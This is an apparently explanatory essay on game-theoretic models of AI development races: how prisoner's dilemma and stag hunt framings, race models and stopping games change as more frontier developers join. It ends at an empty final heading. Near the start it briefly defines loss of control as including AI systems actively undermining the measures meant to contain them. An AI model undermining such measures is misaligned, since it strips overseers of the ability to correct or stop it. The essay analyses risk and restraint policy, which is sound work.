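# How more frontier AI developers change a two-country AI safety game

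## The two-country game and what changes when more developers join

A frontier developer is a firm or state project able to build AI at or near the most capable level of its time. In late 2026 the best-known ones are companies in the United States and China, and much of the writing about AI safety between rivals treats them as two players, one per country. Each country gains by getting ahead, but both lose if people lose control of the technology. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents this situation as a table with four boxes. People use the table to draw conclusions about restraint, which means developing AI more slowly or more safely than a developer would if it considered only its own competitive position.

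Some of those conclusions hold up when a third player joins. Others depend on there being exactly two.

### A harm that rivals share

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to contain them.

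Rivalry depends on who bears the harm. When one country loses an export market, another usually gains it, but nobody gains from an AI system that no one can stop. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said an extinction event would devastate China and the United States along with everyone else.

They disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is, as do researchers in the field. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the scenarios as only weakly plausible on the evidence so far, but recommends that institutions keep monitoring for them. In the game, a government weighs both how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely it thinks one is, so two governments that consider it equally bad can still face different incentives.

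### One table, two games

The clearest version of the two-country game is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk mitigation. Exactly one of them is first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most economic and military tasks. The winner gets a payoff A and the other country gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, which covers uncontrolled AI, misuse and great-power conflict.

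For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. If both countries show restraint, each expects 6. If only one races, it expects 8 and the other expects 4, before subtracting c. Suppose first that the shared cost is small, with c = 1. Each box lists Country 1's payoff first.

| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

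Country 1 does better by racing whatever Country 2 does. If Country 2 restrains itself, Country 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining itself. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. The same is true for Country 2, so both race and get 5, though both would prefer the 6 they would get if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain is worth little because each country gains by breaking it, even when it is sure that the other will keep its promise.

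Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost of 3 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Country 2 restrains, Country 1 now prefers to restrain too, since 6 beats 5. If Country 2 races, Country 1 still prefers to race. The game therefore has two equilibria, both restraining and both racing, in which neither country gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post when a hare runs past. In Skyrms's version (*The Stag Hunt*, 2001), a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone is worth nothing. A hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to stay as to leave will take the hare.

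Fear of losing control can therefore turn the countries' prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this happens when the harm they fear exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing against a restrained rival, which is 2 with these numbers.

Their payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs. Restraint is the better bet when the probability that the rival restrains exceeds that same gain divided by the shared cost, c. This threshold is two thirds when c is 3 and one fifth when c is 10. When c is 1, the threshold is 2, which no probability can exceed, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better bet.

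The reasons for defecting also change. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in a stag hunt defect because they fear their partner won't cooperate, while players in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. Verification, which lets each side check what the other is doing, addresses fear but does little about greed unless it comes with a penalty for defecting.

Repeated play offers another way out of the dilemma. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma with a 60 percent chance of another round each time, in which players either cooperate until betrayed or always defect. Two conditional cooperators then earn 7.5 each over the series, while a defector facing one of them earns 7, which makes the game a stag hunt again. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives once and ends the game. In their repeated version, restraint is easier to sustain when each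 round is unlikely to be the last and when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. A country convinced that AGI is a year away has few future benefits to lose by abandoning restraint.

### How analysts read the US–China case

Despite their report's title, Abraham and colleagues say only that the real case is a prisoner's dilemma if Washington and Beijing both judge the prize larger than the risk. They expect the incentives to keep favouring speed until the two can coordinate, based on a shared knowledge of the danger. Root (2026), another RAND author, starts *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a US–China prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse each time. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating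 existential risks.

Other papers start from the dangers of racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the assumptions that would make the United States want to race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability): that it brings a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make the race ruinous, through war, loss of control or damage to liberal democracy, so the two powers face a "trust dilemma". In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes the simpler point that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

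In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, a Fortune commentary, Babic and Wong (2026) also see a stag hunt, but their argument does not rely on catastrophe. One country's use of an AI model leaves it available to others; for example, anyone can download and run the open models of the Chinese firm DeepSeek. In their game, the reward for cooperating is partly commercial gain and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as a military escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. This argument fits trade better than it fits a military lead, which one side can hold only at the other's expense and which makes the gap between A and B large.

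*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for calculating how bad loss of control would have to be to deter states from racing. In its model, a state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from that catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, racing is the only stable outcome if that multiple is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, which makes the game a stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that cannot occur between evenly matched states.

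Someone who takes extinction seriously would readily assign it a cost of 1.6 victories, but heads of government may not. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. These are decent evidence of what researchers and the public think, but rather indirect evidence of what presidents think. At the Washington summit of September 2026, ABC News reported, Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Earlier that month, Donald Trump had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins." Each kept the same emphasis when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Taken at face value, Xi was talking about the cost of losing control and Trump about the size of the prize. But speeches are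 weak evidence of what leaders believe, and a country that trails has its own reasons to recommend caution.

### A third country at the table

Suppose a third country joins, equal to the other two. The winner's payoff stays at 10, everyone else's at 2 and the shared cost at 3. A racing country is still three times as likely to win as a restrained one. The payoffs for any one country, rounded to one decimal place, are now as follows:

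| One country's payoff | Both others restrain | One restrains, one races | Both others race |
|---|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| It races | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With more developers, the game still has two equilibria, because each player does best to restrain if the others restrain and to race if the others race. Fear of loss of control still separates the games, but the shared cost must now exceed about 2.1, up from 2 with two countries.

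The middle column has no equivalent in the two-country game. It shows that even two countries that trust each other completely will abandon restraint if they expect the third to race, because racing then yields 2.4 and restraint only 0.6. A bilateral deal was enough to secure restraint in the two-country game, but with three countries it works only if the third joins or the other two have good reason to expect it to hold back.

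Restraint also requires more trust when more countries join. With two countries, each had to think the other more than 67 percent likely to show restraint. With three, that threshold rises to roughly 82 percent for each of the other two, if a country judges them independently. Skyrms says of hunts that need everyone that "the problem of trust is multiplied", and traces the idea to David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

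These results assume that a single racer is enough to bring on the whole danger, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues flag as open to change. Suppose instead that each racer adds a danger of 1 for everybody, so that three racers together still produce 3. A country racing alone then gets 5.8 instead of the 4.7 it would get if everyone held back, and racing is the better choice whatever the others do. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, with the same total danger as before when all three race. If each racer adds 2.5, restraint is the better choice whatever the others do. Whether more developers make restraint harder therefore depends a good deal on whether the danger comes from the first reckless project or builds up with each one, which game theory cannot determine.

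### Free riders, holdouts, spoilers and clubs

In the case where danger builds up, each racer creates a harm of 3, spread over three countries, and counts only the 1 that falls on its own country. The other 2 are a hazard externality, the part of the risk that falls on others and that a developer doesn't count. The uncounted share grows with the number of countries. People may also feel less responsible when many others are doing the same thing, but that is a claim about psychology and needs different evidence. So one question is whether, when there are many developers, each counts less of the risk it creates or feels less responsible for it, and whether it then goes faster.

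It also matters how many parties must join before restraint is worthwhile. A stag hunt need not require every hunter. *On incremental deployability* (2018) formally defines the game so that the payoff from hunting deer rises with the number of hunters, while the payoff from hunting hare stays fixed. Hunting deer may therefore become the better choice well before everyone has joined. That point is one kind of minimum participation threshold, the number or share of parties that must join before an agreement is worth keeping. Treaties often include such a number as a condition for taking effect.

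Outsiders can cause trouble as free riders, holdouts or spoilers, three terms that are easy to confuse. A free rider benefits from the safety created by others' restraint without restraining itself. An example is a mid-sized state whose national AI company keeps training at full speed while the United States and China hold theirs back. A holdout stays outside an agreement, either to free ride or to win better terms. An energy-rich government that refuses to sign until the members promise it advanced chips is a holdout, and it may sign as soon as they do. A spoiler is a party whose refusal or defection causes the others' restraint to collapse or makes it pointless, like the third country in the table above.

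One party can be all of these in turn, but a pure free rider needs a benefit that others have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases where some people produce a good and others enjoy it for nothing from cases where the same temptation stops anyone from producing it at all. If one racer is enough to create the whole danger, the restraint of the other two countries produces no safety for the third to enjoy, and the third has spoiled their effort. If each racer adds to the danger, their restraint does some good, and free riding becomes the concern.

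Whether a small club, a group of leading developers or states, can restrain itself without waiting for everyone else depends partly on its lead. In the table, two restrained countries facing one racer would both rather race, but all three are equal there. If the racer is instead a follower, a developer behind the leaders that could catch up if they slowed down, the club has at least the length of its lead before the follower catches up.

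### Who counts as a player

Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but assume in their model that countries steer their firms. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-player framing by arguing that very few places have the computing power and talent for superintelligence. They also concede that a state contains many smaller games. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years, and what helps to win it may conflict with the country's long-run interest.

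The choice of players can change what kind of problem a game describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate change, which is a free rider problem among nations that persist over centuries but may not be one among living individuals, because the old and rich can leave the harm to people not yet born. Similarly, a state that expects to exist in a hundred years and an AI company that expects to be overtaken within a year may weigh the same danger differently.

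The main American developers of late 2026 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The main Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A government can impose a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every developer, on firms in its own territory but not on foreign ones. The US is therefore one player if Washington imposes such a rule and five if it doesn't. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. An American law could have slowed OpenAI too, but not those Chinese companies.

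If eight separate firms played the all-or-nothing game as equals, with the same prize, odds and shared cost, each would need to put the chance of restraint at about 88 percent for every one of the other seven. Two governments that can bind their own firms would each need to put it at only 67 percent for the other. This is the strongest argument for treating states as the players, but it supports adopting national rules and does not show that they exist. Two governments also might not be enough. Babic and Wong point to Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India as countries with AI ambitions and niches of their own, and neither Washington nor Beijing can legislate for them.

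## Race models: what the number of developers does to speed and safety

The games in the previous section gave each player only two choices, to restrain or to race. Real developers can adjust their speed and their safety spending by degrees. Race models allow for this and work out the levels each developer would choose, given what its rivals do. The number of developers is a variable in the formulas, n or N, so a modeller can raise it from two to three to ten and see how speed and safety change.

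In most of these models, the race becomes more dangerous as developers join, but in at least one it becomes safer. The results differ largely because the models combine the danger from each developer in different ways.

### Two early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everybody. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

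Suppose no team knows how capable it or any other team is. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, which is worth se/µ per unit of safety given up. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only if it wins, so its expected loss is 1/n per unit. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). With µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Teams with more rivals take fewer precautions because each team's precautions are less likely to matter.

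More teams also raise the danger when everyone's capability is public, but for a different reason. The leader can then choose a safety level no higher than its lead over the second team divided by e. Above that level, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the gap between the top two tends to shrink as competitors join, which lowers this limit. In the same example, the probability of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

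Adding teams can make the race safer only when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take big risks, because strong ones expect to win anyway. Adding teams makes every team less careful, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, where skimping on safety strongly affects who wins, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. With a µ of 5, where skill mostly decides who wins, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent. At this enmity, five teams are safer than two only where the risk is already below about 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging groups to merge, and thought dividing them useful only in very specific situations.

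Bova and colleagues added a way to make a crowded race safer by shrinking the prize. Firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. A leader who is 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.6. If all firms pledge half the prize, and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety rises to 0.96. Firms are keener to join when the race is more crowded, because they have more danger to escape. But in the version they analyse, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout can stop it.

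In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary model, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more instead of calculating the best one. A safe team spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed, s, and loses everything with probability p. When the final prize is close and large, teams as a group do better by being safe if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, whatever the number of teams, N. But teams that imitate each other end up safe only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

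If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, safety is better for the group once the risk of a ruinous setback passes 33 percent. But two teams adopt it only above 78 percent, and five only above 94 percent. Between these limits, teams race although they would all be better off not racing. This range widens with the number of teams because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The limits barely change if a setback also ruins the safe teams. When the prize is far off and teams depend on their everyday earnings, the dilemma is reversed. Teams can then settle on more caution than is good for the group, and more competitors widen that range too. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, since few boards would keep taking a 90 percent risk of ruin just because others had profited from it.

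### The racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how much safety each developer demands before it will slow down, depending on the number of developers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers N frontier labs in one country during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It devotes a constant share to making its models more capable and another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

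Danger is measured as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 percent a month for a year makes 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent. Slowing down gives safety research more time to make each later model less dangerous, but it also exposes people to the models already in use for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. The "value of a month", V, is Gan's term for the hazard that one more month of delay removes. V is high for labs that put half their computing power into research and low for labs that are barely advancing. A lab's hurdle is the smallest V at which it will accept the delay.

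Every lab that survives the takeoff period is worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab destroys both B and Π for every lab. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies those odds by 2.5. The first lab to arrive is the favourite but can still lose, for instance if customers switch to a later model.

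Take N labs that are exactly level, and let one of them consider arriving earlier. What does it gain for each month saved? It gets everything it expects a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. It also improves its chance of the prize, at a rate of κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by Π, and dividing by the Π/N + B that the lab already expects, gives κ(N − 1)π/N, where

π = Π/(Π + NB)

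is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry. The lab's whole gain is therefore r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

On the cost side, if all N labs arrived a month earlier, the industry's hazard would rise by V. Gan assumes that each lab's systems carry one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that speeds up alone adds only V/N. It keeps speeding up until cost equals gain, at V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

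V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, all labs move together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the full V counts. The hurdle is then just r. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and the prize at three times B, which gives the following hurdles, in percent a month.

| Labs | Prize share π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
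| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

Three racing labs will each accept a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule common to all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

The formula also shows why the hurdle rises. A lab's private gain from saving a month is 2.5 percent with two labs, about 2.8 percent with three and 2.7 percent with four, so it barely changes as rivals are added. But the share of the industry's hazard that a lab counts falls from half with two labs to a quarter with four. Each lab therefore weighs about the same gain against less of the hazard. This is the hazard externality again, and it is what "diluted responsibility" means in a race model.

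Gan instead emphasizes the contest for the prize. Without the contest, three labs would have a hurdle of 0.75 percent instead of 8.3 percent. But if each lab competed for the prize while counting the whole hazard that its research adds, the hurdle would be only 2.75 percent. Counting only one third of the hazard triples whatever a lab gains from speed, including its gain in the contest, so the two forces multiply each other and the credit each gets depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but 39 percent if it is removed second.

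### From hurdles to outcomes

A higher hurdle means that labs put more of their computing power into research. Gan's results by number of labs are as follows.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

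When four labs compete, they already develop AI as fast as they can. They spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and none on serving customers, so adding a fifth lab can't make them go any faster.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the risk from any real lab. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ so that three labs would do that. The row for three labs is therefore an input, and the rows for two, four and five follow from it. Those rows depend heavily on how decisive a head start is. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would run a 49 percent risk, slightly less than the table shows for two labs. Anyone unsure how much the AI market rewards coming first should be about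 as unsure what adding or removing a lab would do.

The common rule in the table is also extreme. It nearly stops capability research, and it takes nearly six years. If a rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best one has a research share of 7.7 percent and a 47 percent risk. The common rule also maximises only the labs' joint payoff. A rule that also counted everyone else's losses from a catastrophe and consumers' benefits from better AI could be stricter or looser.

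Gan also reran the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. Three racing labs then face a 25 percent risk, compared with 3.8 percent under a common rule, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Their hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. Gan can't fit the model to labs that spend half their computing power on research if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make them spend more than that. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those figures also cover scenarios other than a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's.

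More safety research lowers the risk less when labs choose their own speed than when they follow a common rule. If every lab had to spend 25 percent on safety instead of 5 percent, three racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, lets each company choose its own speed, so in this model it can lower the risk but does not slow the race.

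### If each new lab brings its own danger

Gan's baseline assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of labs, which oddly implies that when a fourth lab joins, each of the first three becomes less dangerous. Gan makes this assumption to isolate how the number of labs affects incentives, and does not claim that AI fails this way.

The alternative is to fix each lab's hazard at its three-lab level, so that a newcomer adds its own danger without changing the others'. Each lab's hurdle is then three times its private gain from a month saved, however many labs there are. With a prize of 3B, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Research shares peak at three labs and then fall.

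Responsibility is still diluted here in one sense, because a lab with four rivals ignores the losses of four other companies instead of one. But the lab would lose as much from its own recklessness as before, so the greater harm to others gives it no reason to speed up. Ignoring more harm to others leads to faster development only if the lab's own loss also shrinks.

Total danger can still rise because more labs are each creating some. In Gan's calibrated cases, it rises as the number of labs grows from one to five, but Gan presents this as a numerical result, without proof that it holds generally.

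### Publishing everything, and slowing down alone

Gan finds that if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all slow to the common rule's pace even without the rule. The labs then work from a single shared frontier, which advances with the average of their research, and they all reach the end of the takeoff period together. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer improves its chance of the prize. A lab that adds to its research brings the date forward by only 1/N as much as if all labs had done the same, and it raises the shared hazard by only 1/N as much too. The two fractions cancel, so each lab weighs the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner.

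Openness helps more here than only removing the contest, which would leave three labs with a research share of 0.33 percent and a 12 percent risk. But openness has to be complete and immediate, because a lab has a head start for as long as it delays publishing and a reason to speed up any research it keeps private. Gan doesn't account for published findings also reaching foreign developers, which could turn a race among three labs into a race among many.

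A lab that slows down on its own achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs. Gan models the lone slowdown by holding one lab at a lower research share and letting its two rivals adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
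| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab in three thus delivers a little under a third of the benefit, cutting the risk from 75 to 57 percent. That would be a large reduction for a single company, but by Gan's contest formula, a lab's chance of commercial leadership falls from one in three to about one in a hundred if it adopts the lowest share. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, even setting aside the problem of detecting cheating, because each would gain by speeding up again.

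The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises. A further month of head start then adds more to that chance than before, which encourages speed, but the addition is smaller relative to what the rival already expects, which encourages caution. For small changes, the second effect is larger only if the prize, Π, exceeds N(N − 2)B. With two labs this is always true, so the rival slows down too. With three, the prize must exceed 3B. Gan's baseline value is exactly 3B, so a small slowdown there leaves rivals' speed unchanged. With four, the prize must exceed 8B, so if it stays at 3B, a lab that slows down slightly should expect the others to speed up slightly. The case for leading by example is therefore weaker with many labs than with two.

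### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, new developers bring their own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that share a fixed total of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster and spends less on safety, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

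The number of firms also matters because of what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size. A firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, it expects to lose and races anyway. Firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a firm gains 10 from winning and loses 10 in a catastrophe, and AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe no matter who builds it. With two equal firms, each expects 4 from its chance of winning safely and loses 2 to the risk, for a total of 2. With five, each expects only 1.6 from winning and still loses 2, for a total of −0.4. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on bears the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it expects −2, which is worse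 than racing.

A firm in that position would prefer that nobody built AGI, yet does its best to build it first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. But executives who expect to win, or who want rules that burden smaller rivals, could behave the same way.

Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. When there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to protect that gain and can use the resources to increase both speed and safety. When the number of firms is above the cutoff, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. A government that limited every company's chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms and reduce it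 in one with many. Dziuda favours having fewer competitors, each with enough support to pursue both speed and safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. They expect that if one firm can credibly commit to moving carefully, its competitors will slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's condition on the prize shows how much this depends on the market, particularly on how few competitors there are.

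### When two is the most dangerous number

Polborn, who co-developed the fixed-pool model, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) starts with the physicists of the Second World War who wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In its model, each of N players chooses how far to push a technology. Pushing further makes a player more likely to win the contest, but a catastrophe happens if any player passes an unknown level of power.

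A player who is more careful than the most reckless one gives up chances of winning and makes nobody safer. All players therefore end up equally reckless, and the player who values winning most determines how reckless they can be. A single player has no rival and so no reason to leave the safe range. The danger is greatest with two players and falls as more join, provided that no player values winning more than surviving.

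In Polborn's example, winning is worth a tenth as much as survival, and a technology 1 percent stronger than a rival's improves the odds against that rival by about a third. The probability of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players, 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. With more players, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, so each player has less reason to pursue one, while the catastrophe remains just as bad for each of them.

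These figures describe the best outcome the players can reach. Complete recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by holding back alone. Polborn follows earlier work in assuming that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, which is more plausible for two players than for ten. In the previous section's stag hunt, each added country was one more to trust, and everyone needed a higher level of trust. If the contest is decisive enough, the good equilibrium disappears and everyone is completely reckless, even when the prize is trivial.

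Polborn and Gan reach opposite conclusions but model the incentive to race in the same way. In both models, the proportional gain from pushing harder, for a player level with its rivals, is (N − 1)π/N times a constant for how decisive the contest is. The models differ in how they assign the danger. Gan's baseline divides a fixed hazard among the labs, so each lab's share shrinks as the number of labs grows. In Polborn's model, a player who pushes harder than the others causes all the additional danger and bears the full consequence itself.

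### What the sign depends on

As in the three-country game, whether more developers mean more danger depends first on how AI catastrophes happen. If each developer's systems could escape control independently, the closest match is the case with a fixed hazard per lab. In that case, a newcomer has little effect on how fast the others go but adds its own hazard to the total. If the danger instead comes from whichever system is least restrained, careful newcomers add no danger and may even make the race less intense.

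Polborn's result, however, covers only the special case in which newcomers are no more reckless than the most reckless developer already in the race. In practice, each additional developer might value winning more, or fear catastrophe less, than anyone already competing, and in Polborn's model that one developer sets the level for all. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project built for safety could improve outcomes and encourage private competitors to be more careful, so who enters the race may matter more than the number of developers.

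The effect of adding developers also depends on how large the prize is relative to what a developer keeps if it survives but loses. The common expression for the temptation to race, (N − 1)π/N, is greatest with two developers if the prize is worth less than what the loser keeps, with three if it is worth three times as much, and with four if it is worth eight times as much. The more one expects AI to be a winner-takes-all market, the more developers it takes before adding another reduces the temptation. For states that see AGI as a decisive military advantage, that number could be well above the number of serious contenders.

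The effect of a new developer also depends on whether it competes for existing resources or adds to them. A new company that competes with existing ones for scarce chips and engineers fits the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which fragmentation favours speed. A state that builds its own power stations and data centres fits Gan's model better, because it increases total resources.

Nearly all of the formulas also treat developers as equally capable, but real developers differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, for example, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so a newcomer far behind both does not affect the leader's safety until it starts to catch up.

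## Stopping games: whether restraint spreads and how one distrusted rival can prevent it

In most race models, each developer picks a speed and keeps to it. In stopping games, developers can watch each other and change course, as real developers can, so when one stops, the others may have a reason to stop too. Restraint can spread through any number of developers if each one immediately sees when another stops and knows that the rest are willing to follow. If they learn of a stop late, or doubt a single rival's willingness to follow, they may all keep racing.

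### The point at which a firm wants to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technology improves at the same steady rate until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of a catastrophe, which would permanently end both firms' profits, depends only on the more advanced firm's level and never falls as that level rises. The hazard comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, it ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

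Take a firm that is level with its rival, and suppose that the rival has just stopped. If the firm carries on for another week, it raises all its future profits by a small percentage, but it also runs a small risk of losing them all. It should stop once the risk is at least as large as the gain. In symbols, it stops at the first level t where

D log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

Here π(t, t) is the firm's profit when both firms are at level t, D log π is the proportional rate at which the firm's own progress raises that profit, and λ is the hazard. The discount rate cancels because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

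Fudenberg and Koh call this level the ceiling. Below the ceiling, a firm that is tied with its rival would carry on even if the rival stopped. Above it, the firm wants to stop as long as its rival does too. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic took roughly this position at Davos in January 2026.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for market share while the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows steadily (taking the unit of time as a year). They reach the ceiling after 1.0 years if technology has no effect on market shares, and after 3.5 years if it has a moderate effect, because each firm will then accept more danger to get ahead.

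### Why restraint spreads when everyone can see

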